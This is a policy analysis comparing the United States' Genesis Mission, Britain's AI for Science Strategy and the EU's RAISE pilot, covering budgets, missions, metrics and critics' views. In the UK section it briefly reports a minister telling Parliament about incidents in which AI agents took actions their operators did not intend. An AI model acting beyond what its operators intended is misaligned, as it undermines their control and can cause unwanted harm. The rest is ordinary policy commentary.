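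In the report, Kratsios cites Google DeepMind's 2024 essay at least twice, and his three tests for whether a problem suits AI are the ones the company's researchers use. The White House was therefore using the company's work by mid-2026, but this doesn't show that the essay inspired the Genesis order eight months earlier. The essay and the launch of Genesis also share a stock phrase, which is weak evidence of influence.

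Kratsios proposes measuring success by whether researchers in ten years are free to pursue vital questions that they could not pursue in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* (2026) expects the public to look instead for new cures, products and opportunities in their own communities. Donovan accepts Kratsios's measure and argues that the administration is already failing it. He cites Association of American Universities figures showing that doctoral admissions of American students fell by 13 per cent in 2026, although applications rose by 3 per cent.

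Riddle (2026), in *Trump officials herald a 'golden age' of science*, reported that Democrats in Congress have called the talk of a golden age a cover for the damage to American science. The alleged distraction is from the treatment of universities and research agencies. Whether talk of science also distracts from the dangers of advanced AI is a separate question.

### Does the plan favour companies?

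Donovan mainly complains that Kratsios wrote the report to justify moving public money from universities to the administration's supporters, above all the large AI companies and the firms that run their data centres. Democrats on the House Science Committee objected that a list of priorities dominated by AI, quantum technology, fusion, space, semiconductors and robots would crowd out basic research, according to *美呼吁对“僵化”的科学体系进行重大改革* (李, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist whom Trump removed from the NSF's governing board, compared the plan to cutting down apple trees to get more apple pie.

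Republicans on the committee praised the report, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said that the administration was refocusing research on excellence, accountability and results. Kratsios defends it on more practical grounds, arguing that the computers needed to train the most capable AI models cost billions of dollars and that most of the engineers who can run those computers work for a few companies at salaries no university can match. If public scientists want to use such models, he says, their institutions have to deal with those companies. He adds that AI research already has plenty of capital, so the government should direct AI towards problems whose solution would lead to many further discoveries and uses, rather than fund AI in general.

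The budget guidance attached to his report also answers part of the criticism. It tells agencies to spend a larger share of their money on foundational research, especially in the physical sciences, and, if they plan a large expansion of later-stage work, to explain why companies would not pay for it. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to abandon basic science for commercial products. But a larger share of a much smaller budget can still mean less basic research.

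Universities lead about 60 per cent of the July projects and companies about 7 per cent, so the Genesis awards don't look like a transfer from universities to companies either. However, 157 companies are taking part against 142 universities, and a count of projects doesn't show how much each partner receives. It also leaves out other benefits companies may gain, such as access to federal data and expertise, or customers for their models and computing services. IFP supports these partnerships on condition that publicly funded scientists get to use the companies' resources and learn from their experts. If DOE hands over money, data and expertise without securing this in return, IFP's main argument for the partnerships fails. The terms of the individual agreements will therefore matter more than the number of companies that have signed them.

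## What part does science play in the UK's AI plans?

In 2025 the British government published two main documents on AI, and science is much more prominent in the second. The first, from January, is a general plan for the economy and public services. The second, from November, deals only with science and has a far smaller budget.

### Two recommendations in fifty

UK ministers commissioned the first document, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), from Matt Clifford, chair of the state research agency ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency). Clifford wanted the country to build up its computing power, data and skills, use AI routinely in public services and companies, and have its own firms among the leading AI developers. His main reason is economic growth. He cites an estimate from a report on Google's impact in the UK that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030.

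Only two of Clifford's fifty recommendations mention AI for science by name. Recommendation 1 is for a long-term computing plan that would support AI for science, among other things. Recommendation 50 is to create a unit called UK Sovereign AI to invest in British AI companies, and Clifford suggests science as a field where it might invest early. The count rises to fourteen if it includes every recommendation that would give researchers computing time, data, grants or an institution to work in, although many of these concern research on AI itself, and two are about AI safety and testing.

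| Subject | Recommendations | Supporting research of any kind | Naming AI for science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Data | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Skills and talent | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Regulation, safety and assurance | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Adoption in public services and business | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| British AI companies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 14 | 2 |

The largest group covers adoption, including how departments buy software and expand successful trials. Clifford also praises Britain's "pro-innovation" approach to regulation as good for investment and adoption, without mentioning science.

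Where science does appear, it mainly illustrates what AI can do. Clifford cites an estimate that AlphaFold has saved 400 million years of researchers' time. That is two years for each of the 200 million structures in the AlphaFold database. But by 2020, after half a century of work, researchers had deposited fewer than 200,000 experimentally determined structures in the main public archive. They would never have attempted most of the structures in AlphaFold's database, so predicting those did not save anyone two years of work.

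The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, noticed how little Clifford had written on the subject. Its paper *A New National Purpose* credits his plan with "several references to AI for science" and asks ministers for a detailed strategy. It warns that the United States had committed $12 billion to FASST and urges Britain to keep up, but FASST, a Biden-era plan, came to nothing.

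### What the government accepted and delivered

The UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) on the same day as the plan. It accepted 47 recommendations outright and two in part, and for the remaining one, on copyright and AI training, it pointed to a consultation. It also promised to consult on a law for the most powerful models, but has since postponed the bill. In his foreword to the response, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, mentions scientific discovery once, in a list of benefits that includes shorter hospital waiting lists, quicker planning decisions and AI that can spot potholes.

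A year later, ministers announced that they had met their commitments on 38 of the 50 recommendations. They had often promised only to "explore" or "scope" an idea, or to publish a plan, so the total is less impressive than it sounds. But the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) also lists some solid results. Engineers had switched on Isambard-AI, a large supercomputer in Bristol, and NHS hospitals were using AI to help read a third of their chest X-rays.

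City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) said the money seemed to have arrived and asked whether "the plumbing" was keeping up. Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School, was harsher in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, calling the government's anniversary announcements "a predictable flurry of reassurance".

In the progress report, ministers do not mention the AI for Science Strategy, published only ten weeks earlier, but all three achievements they list for the Sovereign AI Unit involve science. The unit gave computing time to researchers, including a Cambridge team building MACE, a model of how atoms behave in materials. It put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium that measures how drug molecules attach to proteins. It also expanded the Encode fellowships, which place AI specialists in scientific laboratories. Clifford had proposed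 the unit as a way to create national champions in AI, but it began by paying for shared research tools.

### The case for a science strategy

Two ministers, Kanishka Narayan and the former government chief scientist Lord Vallance, presented the AI for Science Strategy in November 2025. They argue that in three years the leading edge of the field has moved "from prediction to action". Their example is a mobile robot chemist in Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a new catalyst.

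The ministers are more careful about the evidence than their foreword suggests. They describe the automation of scientific discovery as "several steps away", and say one of the hardest steps is finding reproducible evidence that AI speeds up discovery in ways that benefit scientists and citizens. They therefore accept that the first claim in their argument still needs proof.

They call AlphaFold "a singular achievement" and credit its success to the archive behind it, the Protein Data Bank. They argue that materials science, fluid dynamics and neuroscience have no AlphaFold because those fields have no such archive. If they are right, the state can do most good by producing data, and much of the strategy's practical detail is about that.

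The ministers concentrate on five areas: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies. They chose these because Britain is already strong in them, they fit the government's industrial strategy and AI seems likely to help. The areas start from very different positions. Fusion researchers have decades of records from British experiments, and medical researchers can use UK Biobank, a large collection of health data from volunteers. For quantum technology, the ministers mention only "evidence" that AI can speed up the design of systems.

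### Data, computers and people

The strategy contains fifteen actions. On data, the UK government prefers making new datasets to cleaning old ones, because scientists can design new ones for a particular problem. It makes exceptions for records that nobody could collect again, such as old measurements of ocean currents. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, will also run three to five pilots to capture "dark data", which includes failed experiments. Journals seldom publish failures, so a model trained on published papers learns much more about what works than about what does not.

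Computing time comes through the AI Research Resource, a national service built around Isambard-AI and Dawn, a supercomputer in Cambridge. The smallest projects can get up to 10,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Larger teams can request 200,000 to one million. For the most ambitious work, ministers offer a "system takeover" of 1.4 million GPU hours in two weeks, enough to keep more than 4,000 processors running day and night.

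The UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity*, the call for larger projects, closed in December 2025. UKRI gave successful applicants processors but no funding, so they had to pay their staff from other grants.

The service is growing fast. According to the UK government's infographic on the action plan (2026), AI computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs (the unit that "exascale" refers to) between 2024 and 2025, and the target for 2030 is 420. Clifford, who proposed the twentyfold expansion, assumed the computing power AI requires would keep growing fourfold every year, which amounts to twentyfold in a little over two years. The expansion would therefore help British scientists a great deal, but it would not keep them level with the companies that train frontier models.

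Ministers aim to start training at least 1,000 doctoral researchers in both AI and a scientific field over five years. They also want better careers for the software engineers and data managers on whom laboratories depend. They would also fund public tests of scientific models, based on a contest in which protein researchers compared their predictions over 25 years. Such tests would make it harder for companies and laboratories to exaggerate what their systems can do.

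### One mission, and then a reorganisation

Ministers planned to organise much of this work around "missions" with deadlines. The first is to "develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030". It covers the laboratory work before a drug reaches patients, including finding a target in the body, designing a molecule that attaches to it and predicting whether the molecule is safe enough to test.

The target is vague, because the ministers do not say when the 100 days begin or how many drugs have to meet it. They note that scientists had a Covid-19 vaccine available in 63 days, but only because others had spent years developing the mRNA technology for different diseases. Drugs that met the target would still need human trials, and the ministers promise only to improve trial design and recruitment.

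They also promised to choose "a handful" of further missions and launch them in 2026. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a second. The pharmaceutical industry's trade association, the ABPI, mentioned only the drug mission when it wrote about British policy that summer in *Why cross-sector collaboration in AI is the key to unlocking new medicines*.

The change of prime minister may be part of the reason. Andy Burnham took office in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was supposed to choose the missions with UKRI. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, science went to an enlarged business department, while responsibility for AI moved to the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office. Responsibility for AI for science is now split between them. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact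 sheet* (2026) says that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and should sit where they can most directly help growth.

University leaders were disappointed, according to the Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). The government faced an urgent question in the House of Lords about the future of funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, 2026). The science secretary, Liz Kendall, and Vallance both left the government. Ben Johnson, a former adviser to several science ministers, predicted "a period of policy flux" in the Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*.

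Narayan kept the AI brief, works across both departments and now attends Cabinet, so the strategy still has at least one sponsor. Individual projects have also continued. A second group of Encode fellows, selected from more than 1,400 applicants, was due to start in September, according to ARIA's *The next companies coming out of UK science* (2026). That month the UKAEA, the British fusion agency, announced a partnership with an American laboratory in *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026). In November the Sovereign AI Unit backed Potential Sciences, a start-up that uses AI to design medicines, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026).

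### What the strategy leaves out about misuse

Narayan and Vallance worry much more about honest scientists making mistakes than about anyone intending harm. They rely on the existing national code on research integrity to limit such mistakes. They are paying 18 early-career researchers to study how AI is changing science, including its use in peer review, and have promised a national survey of how scientists use AI.

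Deliberate misuse gets very little space. It comes up in one sentence about "biological security implications", in the plan for a framework on "AI scientists" that officials are to develop with ARIA and others. The ministers do not mention the AI Security Institute, although it belonged to the same department and tests models for such dangers. They also do not discuss the dual-use problem in their drug mission, which is that a model that predicts whether a molecule is poisonous could help a chemist find poisons as well as avoid them.

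By the autumn of 2026, ministers were discussing AI's benefits and dangers together. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that AI could "accelerate breakthroughs in science and medicine", then turned to incidents in which AI agents had taken actions their operators did not intend. The next month, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) described a budget package that included £165 million for protection against biological threats, which is more than the government had set aside for the AI for Science Strategy, and more money for the AI Security Institute.

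Of the £165 million, £100 million will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives a figure of up to £300 million, including credits from AI companies for the use of their models. The laboratory uses AI for science, so the two aims need not compete. But it came eleven months after the strategy, although ministers could have considered both aims together.

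### How much money is for science?

Ministers allocated "up to £137 million" to the AI for Science Strategy. The money came out of £2 billion that the government was already investing in the Action Plan between 2026 and 2030, so the strategy accounts for at most 7 per cent of that investment. In January 2026, Starmer described a £2 billion commitment as money for computing capacity, but it is unclear whether he meant the same £2 billion.

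In February, the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* (2026) announced a larger sum, with UKRI to spend a "record" £1.6 billion on AI over four years, making AI its largest single area of investment. Despite the press release's title, most of this is not clearly for science. UKRI has six priorities for the money, and only one, "transforming research through AI", directly matches the science strategy. The others include skills, help for businesses and research on AI itself. Neither UKRI nor the government broke down the £1.6 billion by priority.

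UKRI did identify three items, all of which ministers had announced before:

- up to £137 million for the AI for Science Strategy
- up to £250 million for cloud computing in the AI Research Resource
- £36 million to upgrade the Dawn supercomputer.

If all three come out of the £1.6 billion, about a quarter of it had already been announced. The total also includes funding for work that UKRI will carry out for the government, and the government warned that this part could change.

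Some of the rest is going to two new laboratories under the £1.6 billion plan. DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable* (2026) announced them in June 2026, and UKRI describes their subject as fundamental AI research. They may produce methods that chemists or biologists can use, but they are not AI-for-science projects.

Public support for AI in science certainly exceeds the £137 million. UKRI funds more AI work through its ordinary budgets, and the Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million, some of which goes to scientific companies. The government and Wellcome, a medical research charity, have also promised up to £600 million for a service that gives researchers access to health data. But much of that money would have good uses without AI, so counting all of it would overstate the support just as badly.

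The strategy is small compared with the research budget as a whole. Its £137 million, spread evenly over four years, is about £34 million a year, less than half a per cent of the £9.22 billion UKRI plans to spend in 2026–27.

It is harder to tell whether AI funding has reduced funding for other research. UKRI promises that "almost half" of its budget will go to curiosity-driven work, in which scientists choose their own questions. Its plan for 2026–27 allocates £3.65 billion to that goal, about 40 per cent of the budget, though spending on shared facilities may make up some of the difference.

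Physicists have been complaining about their funding. In April 2026, Vallance and the head of UKRI, Ian Chapman, assured MPs that they still meant to protect the number of postdoctoral posts in particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics, and added that this would cost more over time (Vallance and Chapman, 2026, *Correspondence from Minister for Science, Innovation, Research and Nuclear and UKRI CEO*). Their letter is evidence that the budget is tight, but not that AI is the cause.

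### What universities and Parliament made of it

Fourteen universities and colleges, including Oxford, Cambridge and University College London, had signed a joint statement on the strategy by April 2026. They welcomed its ambition and offered to provide training, support interdisciplinary work, improve technical careers, build links with industry and promote data standards. They did not comment on the size of the budget or possible misuse.

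The statement is weak evidence of independent support. It appears on the UK government's website, and its signatories hope that Britain will be "a beneficiary of the change to come", a phrase that also appears in the strategy. At least three of them had a direct interest, since Bristol and Cambridge host the national AI supercomputers and Liverpool runs the robotic laboratory that ministers present as a model.

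MPs have mostly asked how to tell whether the spending works. When Kendall appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2025, she told it, "My No. 1 priority is growth." Members wanted to know how she would measure success. Kendall (2025) replied in a letter that the benefits of research could take decades to appear, and that her department would track measures such as patents, publications, citations, private investment and jobs. She also cited an estimate that every £1 of public money for civil research eventually brings £8 in net benefits.

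That estimate covers civil research in general and gives no reason to prefer AI. Some of the measures are also poorly suited to AI. If AI makes it easier to write papers, as Kratsios warned in Washington, the number of publications will rise whether or not scientists discover more. UKRI's strategy has its own outcomes, but Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Research*, told an MP that they run to 2031.

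Members of the Lords have raised questions about reliability, and one asked what the government was doing to promote oversight and reproducibility when researchers use AI. Vallance (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Research*, answered that officials were working with UKRI and universities on responsible use and protecting research integrity, much as he and Narayan had written in the strategy.

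Parliament's sharpest criticism concerns Clifford. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave him what Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called "a global lobbying role". He intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, which funds a good deal of AI research and is helping to develop the government's rules for AI scientists. Onwurah described this as "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what checks the government had made before agreeing to it, and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing from ARIA to Anthropic.

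## What is the EU's RAISE, and what is it meant to do?

RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is the European Commission's attempt to get countries, universities and companies to pool their resources. National governments provide about 90 per cent of public research funding in the EU, so the Commission has much less direct control over science than ministers in Washington or London. RAISE has no laboratory of its own, and its pilot budget of €107 million is smaller than what Britain alone set aside for its AI for Science Strategy.

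### From a "CERN for AI" to a virtual institute

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024, while she was seeking a second term. CERN is the laboratory near Geneva where European countries jointly pay for particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. According to Science|Business (2025), a news service on research policy, the Commission intends to keep that promise through RAISE, although RAISE will link existing institutions rather than create a new physical one.

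The Commission published the plan on 8 October 2025 as its European Strategy for AI in Science, formally COM(2025) 724. It launched the pilot at a summit in Copenhagen on 3 November.

In the strategy, the European Commission notes that European researchers published more scientific papers using AI than anyone else until 2017, but that China and the US have since overtaken them. It blames this partly on research teams, funding and data being scattered across countries and often incompatible. Researchers who cannot get time on public supercomputers often turn to private providers, and the Commission fears they will come to depend on models that foreign companies own. Most of the leading AI models for biology already come from private developers outside the EU. People who understand both AI and a scientific field are also scarce, and other countries are competing to hire them.

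These problems need different remedies. A shared archive reduces fragmentation no matter who trains models on it. Reducing dependence on foreign models requires Europeans to build good ones themselves, which costs far more.

Commission officials also argued that Europe had an opening because its rivals were disorganised. Science|Business reported in *AI in Science strategy will bring “structure” to spending* that one official told reporters before the October launch that the US and China "do not have a strategy" for AI in science, only a lot of money. But the strategy lists both countries among those that have launched national initiatives in the field, and Trump signed the Genesis order within seven weeks of the launch.

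### Two pillars

RAISE has one pillar for using AI in science and another, "Science for AI", for research on AI itself. The Commission expects each to help the other, and cites Google DeepMind as an organisation where the combination has worked.

Under the first pillar, the Commission will fund "thematic networks of excellence", each bringing together leading laboratories in one field. In the Commission's example, a materials science network would share datasets, build foundation models and connect automated laboratories to design better batteries or solar cells. The plan resembles the American platform but is much smaller.

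*Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, a page from the applicant advisory service Ideal-ist, describes the call for that network. The call offers a single grant of €15 million. At least half the members must already have developed AI tools for research. Members have to agree on the field's main challenges, set targets, clean up and share their data, and create common tests for AI models. They may also pass on up to 15 per cent of the grant to outside groups, with no more than €60,000 for each. That is enough to give 37 groups the full amount, and it is one of the few parts of the scheme that would fund groups outside the strongest laboratories.

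The second pillar has a pilot grant of €17 million for a consortium of leading AI institutes. According to Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*, the consortium's members must draw up a five-year research agenda, jointly supervise doctoral students and postdocs, and act as a distributed "European AI Institute". The call mentions frontier AI, but €17 million could not pay for a frontier model because the computers alone cost billions.

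Liviu Stirbat, who heads the Commission's unit for AI in science, told the Copenhagen summit that the longer-term aim was "not really trying to chase the train now". He wants Europe to prepare for whatever follows large language models, perhaps systems built on the laws of physics. This is a reasonable plan for a latecomer with little money, but it depends on such a successor arriving and on today's leading companies not developing it first.

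### Which money is which

Officials quote several sums in connection with RAISE, and they overlap.

| Sum | Purpose | Relation to the pilot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| €107 million | Pilot grants in 2026 and 2027 | The pilot's own budget | European Commission |
| €75 million | Networks of excellence and doctoral training | Part of the €107 million | European Commission |
| Up to €600 million | Computing time in AI gigafactories | On top of the €107 million | European Commission |
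| €3 million | A project to coordinate the community | On top, from the 2025 programme | European Commission |
| Over €3 billion a year | All spending on AI in the EU's research programme | A target that covers far more than RAISE | European Commission |

All the money comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's €93.5 billion research programme for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025), the press release from Copenhagen, gives the €107 million and €75 million totals without a full breakdown, but the individual calls add up to both. Science|Business lists €28 million for thematic networks, €30 million for doctoral training and €32 million for laboratory automation. With the €17 million for the second pillar, these make €107 million, or €75 million without laboratory automation. Science|Business also counts €30 million for scientific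 foundation models as part of RAISE, so that money seems to be on top of the €107 million.

The pilot's €107 million budget is small even by the EU's own standards. In 2025 alone, Horizon Europe was already putting about €1.6 billion into AI, including some €700 million for AI in science, more than six times the pilot's budget. Critics who judge Europe's effort by the pilot's budget therefore overlook most of the spending, as do supporters who present RAISE as the centre of that effort.

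The target of €3 billion by 2028 is double the 2025 figure and more than a fifth of Horizon Europe's average annual budget. But Horizon Europe ends in 2027, so the target falls in the first year of its successor, whose budget EU governments have not yet agreed on.

### Computing time in centres that do not exist yet

The largest sum, €600 million, is for access to AI gigafactories. According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026), these planned computing centres will each have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips and be about four times as powerful as the largest data centres now running in the EU. The Commission opened bidding for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. It hopes for €30 billion in total, a third of it from public funds.

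The public money will buy computing time and will not pay directly for construction. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from a digital policy think tank, explains the arrangement. Private consortia finance and build the centres. The EU commits to buying time worth up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match that amount. Having a guaranteed customer makes it safer for the operators to borrow and invest. Public authorities are guaranteed a share of the computing time, part of which the Commission intends for scientists and start-ups.

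So far the EU has committed €1 billion to these purchases, presumably including the €600 million from Horizon Europe. Another €4 billion depends on the next budget, which member states are still arguing about. When EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November 2026 to discuss AI, the plan had "yet to fully take off", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*.

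Even on schedule, the gigafactories will not open until mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). That is more than two and a half years after the Copenhagen launch. Until then, researchers can use 19 smaller "AI factories" attached to Europe's public supercomputers. Selected EU-funded projects get priority there and skip the second round of peer review that other applicants face. For most scientists, this access is likely to matter more over the next two years than the gigafactories.

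It is also unclear how much the gigafactories will reduce dependence on foreign companies. Their chips will come from America. Bidders can sign up large international cloud companies as major customers, and the services those companies sell from the centres don't have to meet the EU's sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that the firms with enough demand to fill such centres are largely the ones Europe wants to depend on less. The Commission seems to expect these customers to cover costs until European demand grows, and it requires bidders who rely on a few big customers to show how they will find others.

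Researchers with guaranteed computing time may care less about who rents the rest of the computing centre than about whether the money is going on the right equipment. Open Future argues that the EU is committing to very large computing centres before anyone has shown that European researchers and companies will need them. €600 million would also pay for forty networks the size of the one in materials science.

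### What researchers thought of it

Many people at the Copenhagen summit liked the aims of RAISE but could not tell what it was. Nathan Benaich, who runs an AI venture capital firm and co-writes an annual survey of the AI industry, attended three sessions on it and told Science|Business, "I still have no idea what it is in concrete terms". He considered European investment in AI "perpetually 10-100 times too small". He would gain from more investment, but university leaders without that financial interest also complained about scale. Kurt Deketelaere of the League of European Research Universities called the strategy "quite visionary" and asked for "timely and sustained funding". Jan Palmowski of the Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities accepted a small pilot on condition that the full version be far more ambitious.

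Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association criticised RAISE on different grounds, calling it "a process rather than a structure". He noted that some fields mainly lack data while others lack computing power or trained people. If he is right, more money would not help much until the Commission decided what each field needed.

Other complaints were about Horizon Europe itself. Science|Business estimated that most of the projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. Thomas Riisgaard Hansen, who runs a Danish digital research centre, wished officials had said the money would be available "tomorrow", as at an Apple product launch. Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning specialist at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, said researchers on current projects were still bound by plans made before ChatGPT was released and could not easily change them.

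Ekaterina Zaharieva, the research commissioner, accepted Kreshuk's point and said she wanted to reform the programme so that scientists could change direction midway. On scale, the Commission answers that RAISE will grow in phases, with the main expansion under the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. These changes would help later projects, but the pilot has to run under the existing rules and budget.

### The first year

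The coordination project, SCIANCE, started quickly. The Commission had chosen the proposal by the time of the Copenhagen summit, according to Euro-BioImaging, a European network of imaging facilities. OpenAIRE's *SCIANCE project kicks off* (2026) dates the first meeting to 13 January. SCIANCE brings together research organisations in physics and astronomy, materials, life sciences, earth sciences, and the social sciences and humanities to find out what each field needs and shape RAISE accordingly. This is a sensible response to Jørgensen's criticism, though the Commission designed its first calls before it had SCIANCE's findings.

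The research grants have taken longer. Applications for the €17 million "Science for AI" grant closed in April 2026, and the Commission has since selected a winner. Ideal-ist estimates that the grant agreement will be signed in mid-December, thirteen months after the launch. If it is signed then, work could begin well before the dates Science|Business feared, but this is one grant out of several.

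Only four consortia applied for the grant, partly because the Commission wanted the leading institutes to apply together, and the Commission rejected two of them on formal grounds. The winner scored between 12.5 and 13 out of 15, which is modest for an institute meant to represent the best of European AI research. In another Horizon competition in the same round, where 105 consortia applied for six grants, every winner scored at least 14.5.

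Five consortia applied for the materials science network, and six for networks in agriculture and environmental pollution. The Commission expected to tell them the results in early August.

At the second AI in Science Summit, held in Dublin on 15 October 2026, the Commission opened the RAISE Hub website, a discussion forum and an observatory. It also invited companies and charities to pledge support, mainly non-cash contributions such as software, data, training or computing time. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral, the drug maker Sanofi, the publishers Elsevier and Frontiers, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation as the first to sign up. Mistral will work with CERN on what they describe as the largest foundation model in physics.

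Companies that pledge support must show that it goes beyond their direct commercial interests. That will be hard to judge, because free access to a model is also a good way to win future customers. Two of the pledges come from Nvidia, an American company, and Google DeepMind, which has an American parent. These pledges may help researchers who need tools now, but they may also prolong some of the dependence that the Commission set out to reduce.

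One of RAISE's early products is a registry of good practices, with examples of AI use that other researchers can copy. Chiang Jurado (2026), in *Cross-disciplinary reuse of BioImage.IO AI models in Galaxy*, describes an entry that lets scientists in any field analyse microscope images with existing AI models, without owning a powerful computer. The registry is useful and cheap, and it suits a body whose main job is to connect people. Chiang Jurado writes that RAISE is "at this stage" mostly trying to find out what researchers need.

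The pilot has therefore gained members, partners and a website, but its public budget was still €107 million in June 2026, according to working group notes published by DZS (2026), the Czech agency for international education and research. This is consistent with the Commission's schedule, since it never planned the main expansion before 2028. But the expansion depends on the new EU budget, which governments are still arguing over, and the Commission does not have to report on the strategy's progress until the end of 2027, just before that budget is due to begin.

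The same notes mention a count of around 70 EU initiatives related to AI since 2015, most of them launched in 2024 or 2025 and many still being set up. RAISE could bring some order to these initiatives or just add to their number.

### Trust, safety and sovereignty

In its strategy, the Commission calls "safe, sustainable, human-centric and trustworthy AI in science" a "strategic opportunity". It also writes of a "global race for AI", so it shares some of Trump's urgency. But the Commission presents ethics and transparency as reasons Europe might do well, while Trump's order treats safety mainly as keeping rivals away from American data and technology.

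The Commission usually uses "safety" to mean that researchers can rely on an AI system and explain its results. In one survey it cites, 81 per cent of researchers had worries about AI models, including their accuracy, ethics and privacy. The publisher Elsevier released another survey, of more than 3,000 researchers, during the Copenhagen summit. In that survey, 58 per cent had used AI tools for work, but 39 per cent called them unreliable and 22 per cent called them trustworthy. The Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research, which it revised heavily for the Dublin summit, address problems such as invented citations. The Commission also plans a centre in 2027 that would evaluate scientific AI models and work closely with the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models.

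The grant conditions make the goal of sovereignty more concrete. Winners of the "Science for AI" grant must notify the EU before they transfer ownership of their results or license them exclusively, and the EU can object for up to four years after the project ends. This could stop a foreign company from buying the results of publicly funded work, but not from hiring the people who produced them.

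The Commission discusses deliberate misuse more explicitly than British ministers do, but only briefly. In a passage on biotechnology, it warns that rapid progress and the "dual-use potential" of AI models increase the risk of misuse and call for special safeguards. For general-purpose models, it refers developers to the AI Act and the accompanying code of practice. RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* describes RAISE's own working group on the subject, which has four main questions, on open science, trustworthy methods, legal and ethical rules, and public confidence. None of them is about how to keep scientific models from people who want to do harm.

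## Are the promised scientific gains showing?

The argument for all three programmes depends first on the claim that AI speeds up discovery. Only American officials have promised a specific overall gain, and they have not explained what they are measuring.

### Doubling what?

At the launch, the US Department of Energy promised to double "the productivity and impact of American science and engineering" within a decade, which is equivalent to growth of about 7.2 per cent a year. Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, contains a promise to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment" in research but no such target.

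Officials have since restated the goal in inconsistent ways. The Department of Energy's *Genesis University Summit Breakout Summaries Report* (2026) adds that critical discoveries will take months instead of years, which suggests a gain nearer tenfold than twofold. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), Gil said in June that the mission would double the productivity of America's "trillion-dollar-a-year R&D engine". Companies provide most of that trillion dollars. The DOE laboratories receive about 2 per cent of it, so if they alone doubled their productivity, and output were proportional to spending, the national total would rise by only about 2 per cent. Companies might also double their productivity using their own AI, which would bring the country close to the goal without Genesis.

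The choice of output matters just as much. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that Liverpool's robot chemist ran more experiments in eight days than a typical doctoral student would in four years. That is a speed-up of over 180 times in the number of experiments, but the eight days yielded only one catalyst, which is the output chemists want.

Drugs are closer to what the public has been promised. Kratsios writes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has halved about every nine years since 1950. That is a fall of 7.4 per cent a year, so Genesis would have to reverse the trend at almost the same rate. His data seem to stop around 2007, because he puts the total decline at about eightyfold, which would take only 57 years at that rate.

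The table shows how far a doubling would take three measures above where their old trends would have left them after ten years.

| Output per unit of research | Old trend, per year | Doubled level relative to old trend | Source of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | −7.4% | 4.3 times | Kratsios |
| Improvements in chip density | −7% | 4.1 times | Kratsios |
| Growth in total factor productivity | −5% | 3.3 times | Bloom and colleagues |

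Papers and patents would be much easier to double. AI can draft a paper in minutes, and a company can split one invention into several patents. Drug approvals and economic growth are harder to inflate but respond slowly. A new drug commonly takes a decade or more to get from the laboratory to approval, so most drugs approved by 2035 are probably already in development.

No government appears to have published a baseline for its AI-for-science programme, or a formula for measuring how much AI has raised research productivity. British ministers have listed indicators such as patents and citations, and the European Commission's main numerical target is for spending. In the United States, CSIS noted at the start that nobody had settled how to define and track research output. Almost a year later, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science*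 (2026) announced a "metascience initiative" (research on how research works) to advance the doubling goal.

DOE could still work out a baseline from past records of papers, patents and drug approvals. But if officials choose the measure after seeing the results, they can pick whichever rose most.

### What AI has done for scientists who use it

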